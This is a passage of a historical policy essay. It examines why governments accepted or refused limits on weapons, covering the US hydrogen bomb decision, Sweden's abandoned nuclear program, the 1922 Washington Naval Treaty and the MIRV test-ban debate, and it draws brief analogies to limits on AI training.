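Nobody in 1949 wrote the argument in this form, but it shows where the two sides differed. Even if sole ownership brings no advantage (A is zero), a large enough p and L justify building. The Chiefs thought both were large. The committee's majority put L close to zero because the United States already had an atomic stockpile. They also thought that owning the weapon would hurt the country in world opinion, which makes A small or negative. Fermi and Rabi hoped to reduce p through a pledge.

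Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, treated L as nearly unlimited in a letter to Truman that autumn. He argued that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the Super first, while an American lead would offer a chance of survival. Strauss thought it unwise for the United States to unilaterally renounce any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) describes other advocates as believing that forgoing the weapon meant choosing second-class power at best and was equivalent to surrender at worst.

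A government that accepts this argument has little reason to ask how useful the weapon would be in its own hands. This is a problem for a simple reading of the utility explanation, in which officials keep the weapons they expect to win wars with. The Chiefs feared what the Super might do for the Soviet Union, and did not write that it would win a war for the United States. The scientists considered atomic bombs an adequate reply, but those bombs did not reassure the Chiefs.

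### Truman's decision

On 13 January 1950 the Chiefs answered the committee's military arguments. They repeated that the United States would be in an intolerable position if a possible enemy had the bomb and it did not. They rejected ranking weapons by morality, arguing that war itself was immoral. They also feared that publicly renouncing the Super would look like a first step toward renouncing all atomic weapons, which the United States was counting on to balance the much larger Soviet army.

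Truman had given the question to a special committee of Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal. On 31 January, as Poole recounts, they recommended that the commission determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. Truman approved the same day. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that as commander in chief he had to see that the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor, and that the commission would "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

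The General Advisory Committee had already explained that nobody could establish whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible without building and exploding its essential parts. A feasibility study was therefore closer to a decision to build the weapon than it sounded. In a passage reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the review of American strategy that Truman ordered along with the bomb, the special committee considered whether such a program would prejudge later decisions about stockpiling and use. The committee expected a successful test to greatly increase the pressure to produce the weapon. A limit on developing the hydrogen bomb would have had to take effect before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

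Truman's refusal is easier to interpret than many others. Respected advisers who knew the technology had argued for a specific alternative, so he cannot have overlooked the possibility of restraint. It is harder to say whether he refused because he valued the weapon or because he distrusted Moscow. The two reasons are nearly inseparable because the Chiefs' case depended on the Soviet Union going ahead whatever the United States did. The 1952 proposal helps to separate them.

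### Waiting for a test

By 1952 American scientists had a promising new design for a hydrogen bomb and were preparing to explode a device in the Pacific that autumn. In April the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, again chaired by Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had organized American military research in the Second World War. The panel discussed whether the United States should propose to the Soviet Union, before the first test, that neither country explode a thermonuclear device.

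Like the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, this standstill required no inspectors, because a country needed tests to trust its weapon and other countries could detect large explosions from a distance. If the Soviet Union refused the offer, or accepted it and later tested, the United States could go ahead with its own preparations nearly complete. Waiting would also deny Soviet scientists the radioactive debris of an American test, from which they might learn about the design. The test was due within days of a presidential election, so a delay would leave the choice to the next president.

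Officials who wanted to hurry saw the same facts differently. One memorandum to the special committee assumed that the Soviet Union might be as far along as the United States. It estimated that it would take about a hundred hydrogen bombs to matter, and warned that it would be disastrous if the Soviet Union had them first. A test ban would also have left laboratories free to work, so a government could have prepared a device in secret and exploded it when it chose, with a head start over a rival that had let its own program slow down. The special committee rejected the ban in October 1952. On 1 November the United States exploded its device, with a force equal to about ten million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

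If officials had objected only to undetectable cheating, the standstill should have appealed to them much more than a ban on research, since a violation would have been visible. They rejected it anyway. They seem to have feared losing time more than being deceived, and better detection does little to reduce that fear. But Washington never made the offer, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it or on what terms.

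York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the dates of the two programs to estimate how far waiting would have set the United States back. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel and released as much energy as about 400,000 tons of TNT, but its design could not be scaled up like the Super's. The Soviets did not test a true Super until November 1955. York concluded that if the United States had followed its scientists' advice and begun a full effort only after the 1953 test, the two countries would probably have reached the Super at about the same time, and at worst the United States would have lagged briefly. Meanwhile it would have had a large stock of fission bombs, including a type tested in November 1952 that was about thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

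The estimate supports the General Advisory Committee on the most important point in its argument. Given the actual pace of Soviet work, the United States could have waited several years and still had a comparable weapon by the time it faced a Soviet Super, so L was smaller than the Chiefs believed.

York's estimate is weaker evidence about the decision itself, because York knew the Soviet schedule and Truman did not. The estimate also assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial design about as quickly after a late start, but they found it in 1951, during the expanded program that Truman had approved. It also cannot show how Soviet leaders would have reacted to American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that they would have taken it for a trick or for weakness and continued regardless. If he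 was right, the Soviets would not have followed the example that the majority hoped to set, though the United States might still have been safe.

York's conclusion also depends on how much a short lead matters. A Soviet lead of a year in hydrogen bombs would have been alarming, but the United States could still have destroyed Soviet cities with its fission bombs during that year. The same delay would be fatal if a new weapon could disarm the other side in a few months. York's reassurance relies on the American stock of fission bombs, so it would not apply to a weapon with no substitute.

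### Sweden prepares a bomb

Swedish officers asked for a study of atomic weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Sweden belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union. The historian Thomas Jonter reconstructed the program from the declassified files of Sweden's defense research institute (FOA) for a report to the country's nuclear inspectorate. In its first report on atomic weapons, in 1948, FOA judged the program's prospects to be good because Sweden had capable scientists and large, though low-grade, uranium deposits.

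Bergenäs describes the Swedish program as a joint venture between government and business, unlike the state-run programs of most other countries. FOA worked on the weapon, while AB Atomenergi, a company partly owned by the state, developed reactors that could produce both electricity and plutonium. The reactors would run on natural uranium and use heavy water to slow neutrons and sustain the chain reaction. Sweden would therefore not need to import enriched uranium, which the United States would not sell for weapons.

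By 1953 the researchers had settled the basic form of the bomb, a fairly small plutonium weapon for the battlefield. They later planned for a hundred. In *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), Jonter concludes that by 1955, two years earlier than other scholars had thought, the country had a latent capability, meaning the knowledge to begin concrete preparations. At that time FOA expected to produce the first bomb within six years if work sped up.

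Sweden's supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. He wanted them mainly to use against an invasion, and secondarily to deter one. The people who would have to fight with the bomb therefore saw it as a valuable weapon. Because an invading army gathers ships, troops and vehicles in a few places, a small country with a few dozen nuclear weapons might hope to break up an invasion that its conventional forces could not stop.

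### Two years of postponement, then ten more

The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favored the bomb. He had studied physics at university and discussed the subject with leading scientists, including Niels Bohr. His Social Democratic Party was split, and Inga Thorsson, who led its women's federation, campaigned against the weapon. The Conservatives wanted it. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Erlander persuaded his party's board in 1956 to put off a decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about production, and that a Swedish decision would complicate the disarmament talks between the superpowers.

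By 1958, scientists were confident they could build the weapon, and FOA offered parliament two programs. One would design a bomb, and the other would study how to protect the country against nuclear attack. In July, parliament chose protection research and again postponed the decision on whether to build a bomb. Politicians called this policy "freedom of action". It gave the bomb's supporters time for technical preparations and its opponents time to organize.

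The two kinds of research were hard to separate. In 1960 the government refused FOA's request for 5.6 million kronor to gather information for designing a bomb, and a directive forbade work on basic technical and economic information for making one. Yet that year AB Atomenergi completed detailed studies for FOA on producing weapons-grade plutonium, with estimates of cost and staff. Olof Forssberg, who investigated the program for the government in 1987, found that the ban covered only research aimed directly at design. The journalist Christer Larsson claimed that a small circle had deceived parliament and carried out secret weapons work. Jonter thinks that Larsson went too far, but finds that FOA exceeded its limits at least a couple of times. American officials later had the same trouble separating offensive from defensive biological research.

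Public opinion moved sharply against the bomb. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes favored it and 36 percent opposed it, but by 1965 only 17 percent favored it and 69 percent opposed it. Erlander had private doubts as early as 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. His reason was partly strategic, since a country with nuclear weapons may become a target for them.

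### The bomb and the defense budget

The armed forces were slower to change their minds. In 1961 the supreme commander's working party still gave several arguments for acquiring the bomb. It thought that Sweden could build a crude device as soon as it had the plutonium, but did not expect regular production before the end of the decade. By then the unity behind Swedlund's proposal was breaking down.

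Money was one reason. The army and navy feared for their own budgets because they expected most of the nuclear funds to go to the air force, whose aircraft would carry the bombs. The air force also had doubts, because it might have to cancel or scale back an expensive new fighter to pay for the bomb. Jonter also points to the Kennedy administration's move away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes at the start of a war. As American thinking changed, Swedish planners reconsidered their own need for the bomb. In 1965 the supreme commander called the bomb a political matter and asked only for money to continue research.

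The budget dispute shows that a weapon's value depends on what else a government could buy. Swedish officers could see value in nuclear weapons and still give them up, as long as each service thought the last few hundred million kronor would do more for the country's defense, or for the service itself, if they went to fighters, ships or tanks. If officers had thought Sweden would lose any war without the bomb, they would have been less willing to give it up for fighters.

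At the end of the 1950s, the United States also cut the price of enriched uranium for foreign power stations, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. Reactors that burned this fuel and used ordinary water became cheaper than Sweden's heavy-water design, but weapons-grade material is harder to get from them. The military program thus lost much of the civilian industry that was supposed to support it. According to The National Interest's *Sweden* (2020), delays in civilian nuclear energy had pushed the expected date of a bomb from 1966 to 1972, and this probably kept the armed forces from getting one. The delay helps explain why opponents had time to win, but not why the armed forces stopped pressing for a faster program.

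### Protection without a promise

Sweden was officially neutral, so it could not ask for a formal American guarantee, but it worked closely with the United States on defense in the late 1950s and received permission to buy and build American missiles. By 1960 Washington firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, partly because it feared that other countries would follow the example of a peaceful democracy. That April, a National Security Council policy paper stated that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a response by NATO or the United Nations.

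Jonter found no evidence that American officials ever told the Swedish government about this. Swedish commanders seem to have noticed a change in the American attitude and concluded that American nuclear weapons now covered their country. That conclusion made it easier for them and the Conservatives to abandon the bomb. In *Sweden Without the Bomb*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Cole calls the logic "most astonishing", because Sweden was relying on a nuclear alliance it had not joined.

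The belief that the United States would defend Sweden may have been less reckless than it sounds. A Soviet attack on Sweden would have threatened Norway and Denmark, both NATO members, so the United States had its own reasons to resist one. Still, an unspoken American promise was a weak substitute for a Swedish bomb. Swedish commanders accepted it anyway, which suggests either that they no longer valued the bomb very highly or that they had few means of getting it by then and wanted a respectable reason to stop.

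The causes are difficult to rank. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, lists public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military aims, American pressure and stronger international norms. In his later article, he doubts that Sweden would have reversed course without Erlander's political skill. Cole's *Atomic Bombast* treats the outcome as resulting from many separate decisions. Erlander began to doubt the bomb while the armed forces still wanted it, so a fall in its perceived military utility cannot have been the first cause. But the armed forces had largely stopped fighting for it by the time he gave it up for good, and he never had to overrule united commanders who thought the country would be lost without it.

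### Renunciation under protection

Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968. The treaty allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, and they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. These members therefore renounce having nuclear weapons as well as accepting a limit on developing them.

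By the standard that Downs and colleagues use, the treaty required less of Sweden in 1968 than it would have ten years earlier. In principle, Sweden had nearly everything it needed to build a bomb, but it still lacked a plant to separate plutonium, a secure supply of heavy water and a finished means of delivery, and the armed forces were no longer pressing to get them. Its scientists kept their knowledge, so Sweden could have started again, but this would have taken years and inspectors would probably have noticed.

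Many of the other countries that gave up the option, such as West Germany and Japan, were formally allied with the United States. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had no comparable guarantee, stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. This pattern suggests that an ally's arsenal can substitute for a country's own. It was not enough for every government, since Britain and France built their own bombs despite belonging to NATO. French leaders in particular doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

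South Africa offers a rough check on this explanation, because it had no such protector and had built the weapon. It later dismantled its arsenal, according to The National Interest. It did so around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. That timing fits the view that a weapon loses value as the danger it was meant to meet fades, although the outgoing white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors.

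The United States could not have followed Sweden's path in 1950, because it was the protector in the Western alliance and had only its own arsenal to depend on. It also had one main rival, the Soviet Union, and officials compared every weapon with what the Soviets might have. Sweden could never have matched the Soviet nuclear arsenal, so its officers asked the narrower question of whether a few nuclear weapons would do more to stop an invasion than the aircraft and ships they would replace.

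A leading power, then, needs a substitute that it already owns and trusts against the new weapon itself. Oppenheimer's committee believed that the United States had one in its atomic bombs, and York's later work suggests that the committee was probably right. The Chiefs were not willing to take the risk, and Truman sided with them. Sweden trusted a much less certain substitute, which belonged to a foreign government that had made no promise. The quality of the substitute therefore seems to have mattered less than how much each government thought it would lose if the substitute failed, and whether it believed that its own restraint would leave a rival alone with the weapon.

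## Battleships: a prized weapon that was capped

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the strongest counterexample to the rule that states never limit a weapon they consider decisive. In it, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battlecruisers. The three largest navies scrapped ships that were afloat and abandoned others that were half built. The five governments bargained over how many of a prized weapon to own, which was not the question in the American argument over the hydrogen bomb or the Swedish argument over the atomic bomb.

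### What the admirals believed

Walter Long, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons in March 1920 that his naval advisers expected the big ship to be "the predominant factor in naval warfare", and that the Admiralty believed it was the decisive factor in war. According to the New Zealand Times' *Defence by Sea* (1920), the Admiralty warned in a memorandum that giving up capital ships at once for a "visionary scheme" of aircraft or submarines would leave Britain without sea power. The General Board, senior officers who advised the American navy secretary, also called the battleship the principal unit of the fleet, in a report quoted in the Waikato Times' *United States' Navy* (1921). The board urged that no arms limitation should alter the large 1916 building program, part of a plan to equal the strongest navy in the world.

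The admirals were asking for money when they made these claims, but they held to them after the treaty had settled the matter. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, said in 1923 that the capital ship was a match for any weapon used against it, according to the press report *The Royal Navy*. Three years later, the U.S. Naval Institute's *He that commands the sea .... commands the world itself* described the heads of the American, British and Japanese navies as satisfied that the capital ship was still the strongest force at sea, though the public had begun to doubt it.

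Some officers also doubted the battleship's value. Admiral Sir Percy Scott called building battleships "insane policy". Long told the critics who favored air power that their developments "have not come yet". But the Admiralty conceded in its own memorandum that the battleship might one day become partly submersible or even fly.

In June and July 1921, American aircraft bombed captured German warships off the Virginia coast to test the critics' case. *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921) is an account of the trials by the officer who had commanded the fleet's aircraft. The largest German target was the battleship Ostfriesland. On the first day of attacks on the ship, pilots dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds. Thirteen hit and did little damage, but others exploded in the water alongside and opened leaks in the hull. The next day, pilots attacked with somewhat heavier bombs and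 then dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None of these hit the ship, but three exploded close enough to damage the hull extensively, and the ship sank 22 minutes after the first 2,000-pound bomb fell.

The Ostfriesland was an easy target. It lay at anchor with no crew to repair leaks, no anti-aircraft fire and no fighters to protect it, and a line of destroyers guided the pilots to it. In another test, seaplanes had to find the old American battleship Iowa as it moved under radio control. They found it, but only two of their 80 dummy bombs hit. Johnson thought this result was better than it looked, because near misses could sink a ship and a target as large as the Ostfriesland would have been hit 15 times.

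The head of the Army's air service, General Menoher, said the trials had shown that a bomb from the air could sink a battleship. The Press's *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) reported naval officers' reply that in war the Ostfriesland would have survived almost undamaged. A joint board of the Army and Navy concluded that the battleship was still the country's chief defense at sea, according to the New Zealand Times' *Battleship Supreme* (1921). Johnson supported that view by pointing out that bombers from shore could threaten ships 100 to 200 miles out, but the navy had no aircraft carriers, and heavy bombers could not yet operate from one. The governments that met in Washington that November were therefore bargaining over a weapon that most of their naval advisers still thought supreme.

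### The terms

President Warren Harding and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference with speeches printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes 1921). Hughes, advised by American naval experts, said that the tonnage of capital ships could fairly measure the relative strength of navies. He proposed to stop all building programs, scrap some older ships, and begin no new capital ships for at least ten years.

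The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept most of this plan. It listed by name the ships that each navy could keep, and set totals that the fleets would reach as new ships replaced old ones:

| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Final limit, capital ships | Limit, aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
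| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan could have three tons of capital ships for every five American or British tons. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. Navies normally could not replace a ship until it was 20 years old, and could not start building any replacements until November 1931.

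The building holiday had exceptions. Japan insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. In return, the United States could finish two ships, which the press report *Smaller Navies* described as about 90 percent complete. Britain could build two new ones, because nearly all its ships were designed before the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Both countries had to scrap older ships in exchange. France and Italy could start replacements in 1927.

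The three largest navies gave up 68 ships, according to Salmond (1922), *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, the report of New Zealand's delegate. Britain gave up 20 and Japan 18, more than 400,000 tons in each case. The United States gave up 30 ships totaling 845,740 tons, including 15 still under construction, on which the government had already spent 332 million dollars. That figure follows Hughes's original proposal, before a compromise saved two of the ships. France and Italy scrapped nothing.

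### Why five governments could agree

Hughes based the limits on existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. A battle fleet exists mainly to fight another battle fleet. If two navies shrink by the same proportion, the ratio between their strengths stays the same, and each can expect roughly the same result in battle as before. The General Board valued battleships because other navies had them. Ministers could accept that reasoning and still conclude that they needed fewer, provided everyone else had fewer too.

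The ratio was harder for Japan to accept, because its delegates had wanted at least 70 percent of the American total. But without a treaty, the United States could afford to build far more ships than Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. The treaty barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. An American fleet in Japanese waters would therefore have to fight far from a major base.

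The limits were easy to check without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that many people could see. Each government had to tell the others when it authorized a replacement, when it laid the keel, how large the ship would be and when it was finished. A navy scrapping a ship had six months to remove its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, along with either its engines or its side armor and conning tower. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Weight was easier to misreport, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers later exceeded their limit. But in the terms of Downs and colleagues' model, the gain from cheating was small, because rivals would probably notice a forbidden battleship long before it could fight.

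The cost of building ships gave the governments a reason to want limits. Hughes warned that each new ship would lead a rival to build another as long as countries could pay. Long's Admiralty was already under orders to economize, and he told the Commons that it was difficult to find a possible enemy. Germany, the main possible enemy before the war, no longer had a navy. The five countries at the conference had fought on the same side and controlled most of the world's naval armament. These conditions allowed ministers to overrule their advisers. Nine months after the General Board had asked for the 1916 program to continue unchanged, Hughes proposed to scrap most of its unfinished ships.

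Any of the governments could also suspend most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval defense, and after 1936 any could end the treaty with two years' notice.

### Submarines and cruisers

The agreement did not cover submarines. Russia had proposed giving them up in 1899, and Scharre and Lamberth quote a Belgian delegate who recalled that most powers had seemed ready to agree if everyone did. By 1921 German submarines had shown how much damage they could do to merchant shipping. Britain proposed abolishing submarines on humanitarian grounds, but abolition was also strongly in its interest. Salmond reports that Germany had kept only nine or ten at a time near the British coast, while Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to oppose them.

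The same numbers made submarines attractive to countries that could not afford a large battle fleet. France had given up trying to match the largest fleets almost twenty years earlier because of the cost, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* (1921). At Washington it accepted the ratio for capital ships but refused it for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines, according to the press report *Capital Ships*. French delegates argued that the fault lay in how Germany had used the submarine. U.S. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels said that no nation preparing for war at sea could risk neglecting the submarine, according to a newspaper article reprinted in theleansubmariner's *January 1921* (2021).

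Governments instead tried to regulate how submarines fought. A treaty signed at Washington in 1922, which never took effect, and agreements of 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules on sinking merchant ships. Those rules had already broken down in the First World War, when Britain told its armed merchant ships to fire on or ram submarines. On 3 September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules, but Germany relaxed them within weeks, partly because merchant ships were reporting submarines' positions by radio. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

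Once the submarine ban failed, Britain refused to limit the number of cruisers and destroyers that might have to hunt submarines. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. The largest navies soon began building cruisers up to those limits. Britain also built its two new battleships up to their 35,000-ton limit. Despite that limit, Rockwell and Heffernan, in *Professional Notes*, expected them to be the most formidable warships afloat.

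The treaty let navies convert two ships that they would otherwise have scrapped into large aircraft carriers, which later displaced battleships. The United States and Japan both did so. The treaty set no limit on aircraft. Salmond noted the criticism that it restrained the battleship but not its most formidable enemy.

### London and the Japanese exit

Negotiators met at Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships, but failed because they could not agree on how many cruisers Britain needed to protect its trade. At London in 1930, Britain accepted 50, although the Admiralty had long asked for 70, according to *British Naval Policy*. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed on limits for destroyers and submarines. All five powers extended the battleship holiday by agreeing to lay down no replacements from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of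 Naval Armament*).

Japanese officers had long resented the ratio. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of a new London conference just over a year later. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without Japan in 1936. It limited the size and armament of ships but not total tonnage. It reduced battleship guns to 14 inches, but an escalator clause restored the 16-inch limit if Japan did not agree in time. Japan did not, and in 1937 it laid down the Yamato, with guns of about 18 inches. The next year the three governments raised the limit on battleship size to 45,000 tons.

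### A cap without renunciation

The treaty rules out a strict version of the utility explanation, in which governments refuse any limit on a weapon they think will decide wars. It limited even the next generation of battleships, since several navies had planned ships well above its 35,000-ton limit. The explanation is more plausible if governments value such a weapon for the advantage it gives them over rivals, which a cap can preserve.

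It is uncertain how much the cap reduced battleship building. Britain had largely stopped building before the conference, and Congress might have refused to finish the American program, so the two governments may have given up ships they would not have built anyway. That is less plausible for ships on which the United States had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, or for Japan's unfinished battleships. The cap probably deprived the American and Japanese navies of some ships they would have completed, though fewer than they agreed to give up.

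No government offered to give up its battleships, and the five together kept 70. When Britain proposed abolishing submarines, the countries that depended on them refused. Under the cap, a navy with 18 battleships could still fight one with 22, and a country that caught a rival cheating had time to build more. If every navy had scrapped its battleships, the first to finish a new one would have had no equal at sea.

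The negotiators at Washington also had fleets to count, so they could base limits on the ratio between them. A government has no such ratio to preserve when it wants to limit a weapon nobody has yet built, such as a hydrogen bomb in 1949 or an AI model above a training limit. The Joint Chiefs could not have asked for five hydrogen bombs to the Soviet Union's three, because any limit before the first test would have left both countries with none.

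## Missile and nuclear test bans: one refused, one signed

A test ban is the closest precedent for a limit on AI training, because it stops a weapon before anyone has shown that it works. An early example, the 1952 proposal to postpone exploding a hydrogen bomb, never reached Moscow. Two later proposals got further. In 1969 and 1970, American arms control officials and many members of Congress wanted to stop tests of a new kind of missile, but President Nixon let the tests finish. In 1996, the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, after carrying out about as many as all other countries combined.

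### Several warheads on one missile

The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s engineers learned to fit several on a missile, at first in a cluster that fell together on one target. Later designs used MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), warheads that can each hit a different target. After the rocket burns out, a small powered platform called a bus releases one warhead, changes course slightly and releases the next. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, dates the American program to January 1965 and the first flight test to August 1968. By June 1969 the United States had run seven tests with its land-based Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the following year.

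The Pentagon's main argument for MIRVs was that they would get through Soviet missile defenses. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow whose interceptors carried very large nuclear warheads, and one explosion might destroy a cluster of incoming American warheads. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the American warheads therefore had to be spread further apart. The subcommittee's report, *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), gave estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion for fitting MIRVs to about half of the Minuteman missiles and most missile submarines.

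The same technology could destroy missiles in their silos. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys and gains nothing by firing first. With eight per missile, every missile it fires can destroy four. In a crisis, both governments would then have reason to fire before they lost their missiles.

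The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which prepared American negotiating positions, applied this reasoning to the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. It predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every Minuteman silo.

Neither supporters nor critics of MIRVs claimed that the weapons would win a war. The critics accepted that MIRVs would work but considered them redundant. They argued that the United States could already overwhelm any Soviet defense it was likely to face, and that it could add submarines or strengthen its silos if the defense grew. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, later answered that the other options cost more and that Congress was hostile to defense spending.

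### The point of no return

A ban had to come before testing was finished, because satellites and radar could observe test flights, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. Once one country had tested MIRVs enough to trust them, its rival would have to assume it was deploying them. The House subcommittee called this the "point of no return", and in October 1969 it found no firm evidence that either country had reached it. The Pentagon expected to finish testing in June 1970.

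Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate joint halt to MIRV tests. In the House, 113 members sponsored resolutions for a moratorium. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency and the chief American negotiator, went further. His plan, which he called "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defenses. Smith reasoned that if Soviet defenses stopped growing, the threat that justified MIRVs would never develop.

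Two members of Kissinger's staff came to endorse Smith's plan, and Laird agreed in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. By September Laird had changed his mind, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet defenses well enough. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

Nixon and Kissinger saw the American lead as a reason to continue. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union was still building, and Nixon wanted better technology to make up for the loss of numerical superiority. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to hold firm. He gave the American delegation no authority to raise the subject when talks opened in Helsinki that November, and the Soviet delegation did not raise it either.

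In 1949 the Joint Chiefs had mostly feared that the Soviet Union might build a weapon the United States lacked. Nixon also liked the prospect of having one that the Soviet Union lacked. That motive makes a development limit especially hard to accept, because the leading country would give up an advantage it expects within months, while its rival would give up a program that may be years from success.

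### Two incompatible offers

In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke calling on both countries to immediately suspend deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The vote did not bind Nixon, but it made an outright refusal to discuss MIRVs awkward. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* listed his four negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs.

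At Vienna that month, the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing, without inspections.

Each government's proposed ban left out the activity it most wanted to continue. American engineers had nearly finished their tests and Soviet engineers had not begun, so the American proposal to ban testing would have hurt only the Soviet program. It would also have let American factories build up a stock of proven warheads, ready for use if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet proposal banned production but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up while American factories stood idle.

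An American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), blamed Moscow for the failure. It argued that the United States had chosen the activities easiest to verify, and that the Soviet Union had refused the inspections needed to verify its own proposal. Kieninger, working from declassified files, concludes that Kissinger demanded inspections because he knew the Soviet Union would reject them, which meant the offer would satisfy Congress without any risk of an agreement.

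Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gave the same explanation in his memoirs. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) and adds that the American conditions were even harsher than Dobrynin remembered, including inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early warning radars. Dobrynin also recalled Kissinger teasing him about how clever it was to propose banning something only the other side had.

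John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspections, and Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed. A ban on flight tests would have addressed most of the fear of cheating, but the White House still did not want one. This makes it easier than usual to separate two reasons for refusing a ban: the value of the weapon and distrust of the rival.

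In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon argues that Washington wanted the freedom to match the Soviet buildup and to target Soviet missiles. He thinks hard-liners in Moscow wanted MIRVs too, so a more sincere American offer might also have failed. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger at the time, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs a fateful decision that harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and strict limits on missile defense, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

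The MIRV case therefore extends the utility explanation to weapons that are not decisive. American leaders refused to limit a weapon that was useful, fairly cheap and almost ready, although other weapons could have served much of the same purpose.

### Deployment and regret

The United States finished testing MIRVs in the summer of 1970 and was deploying them by 1971. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, signed in 1972, capped missile launchers but not warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year forbade both countries to develop, test or deploy missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty also limited Soviet defenses to two sites, so MIRVs lost much of their original purpose. The United States kept deploying them to offset the larger number of Soviet missiles.

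The American lead in warheads looked comfortable at first. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan in June 1972 that the 1,710 missiles allowed to the United States would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger assured senators that this lead would last as long as the agreement did, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

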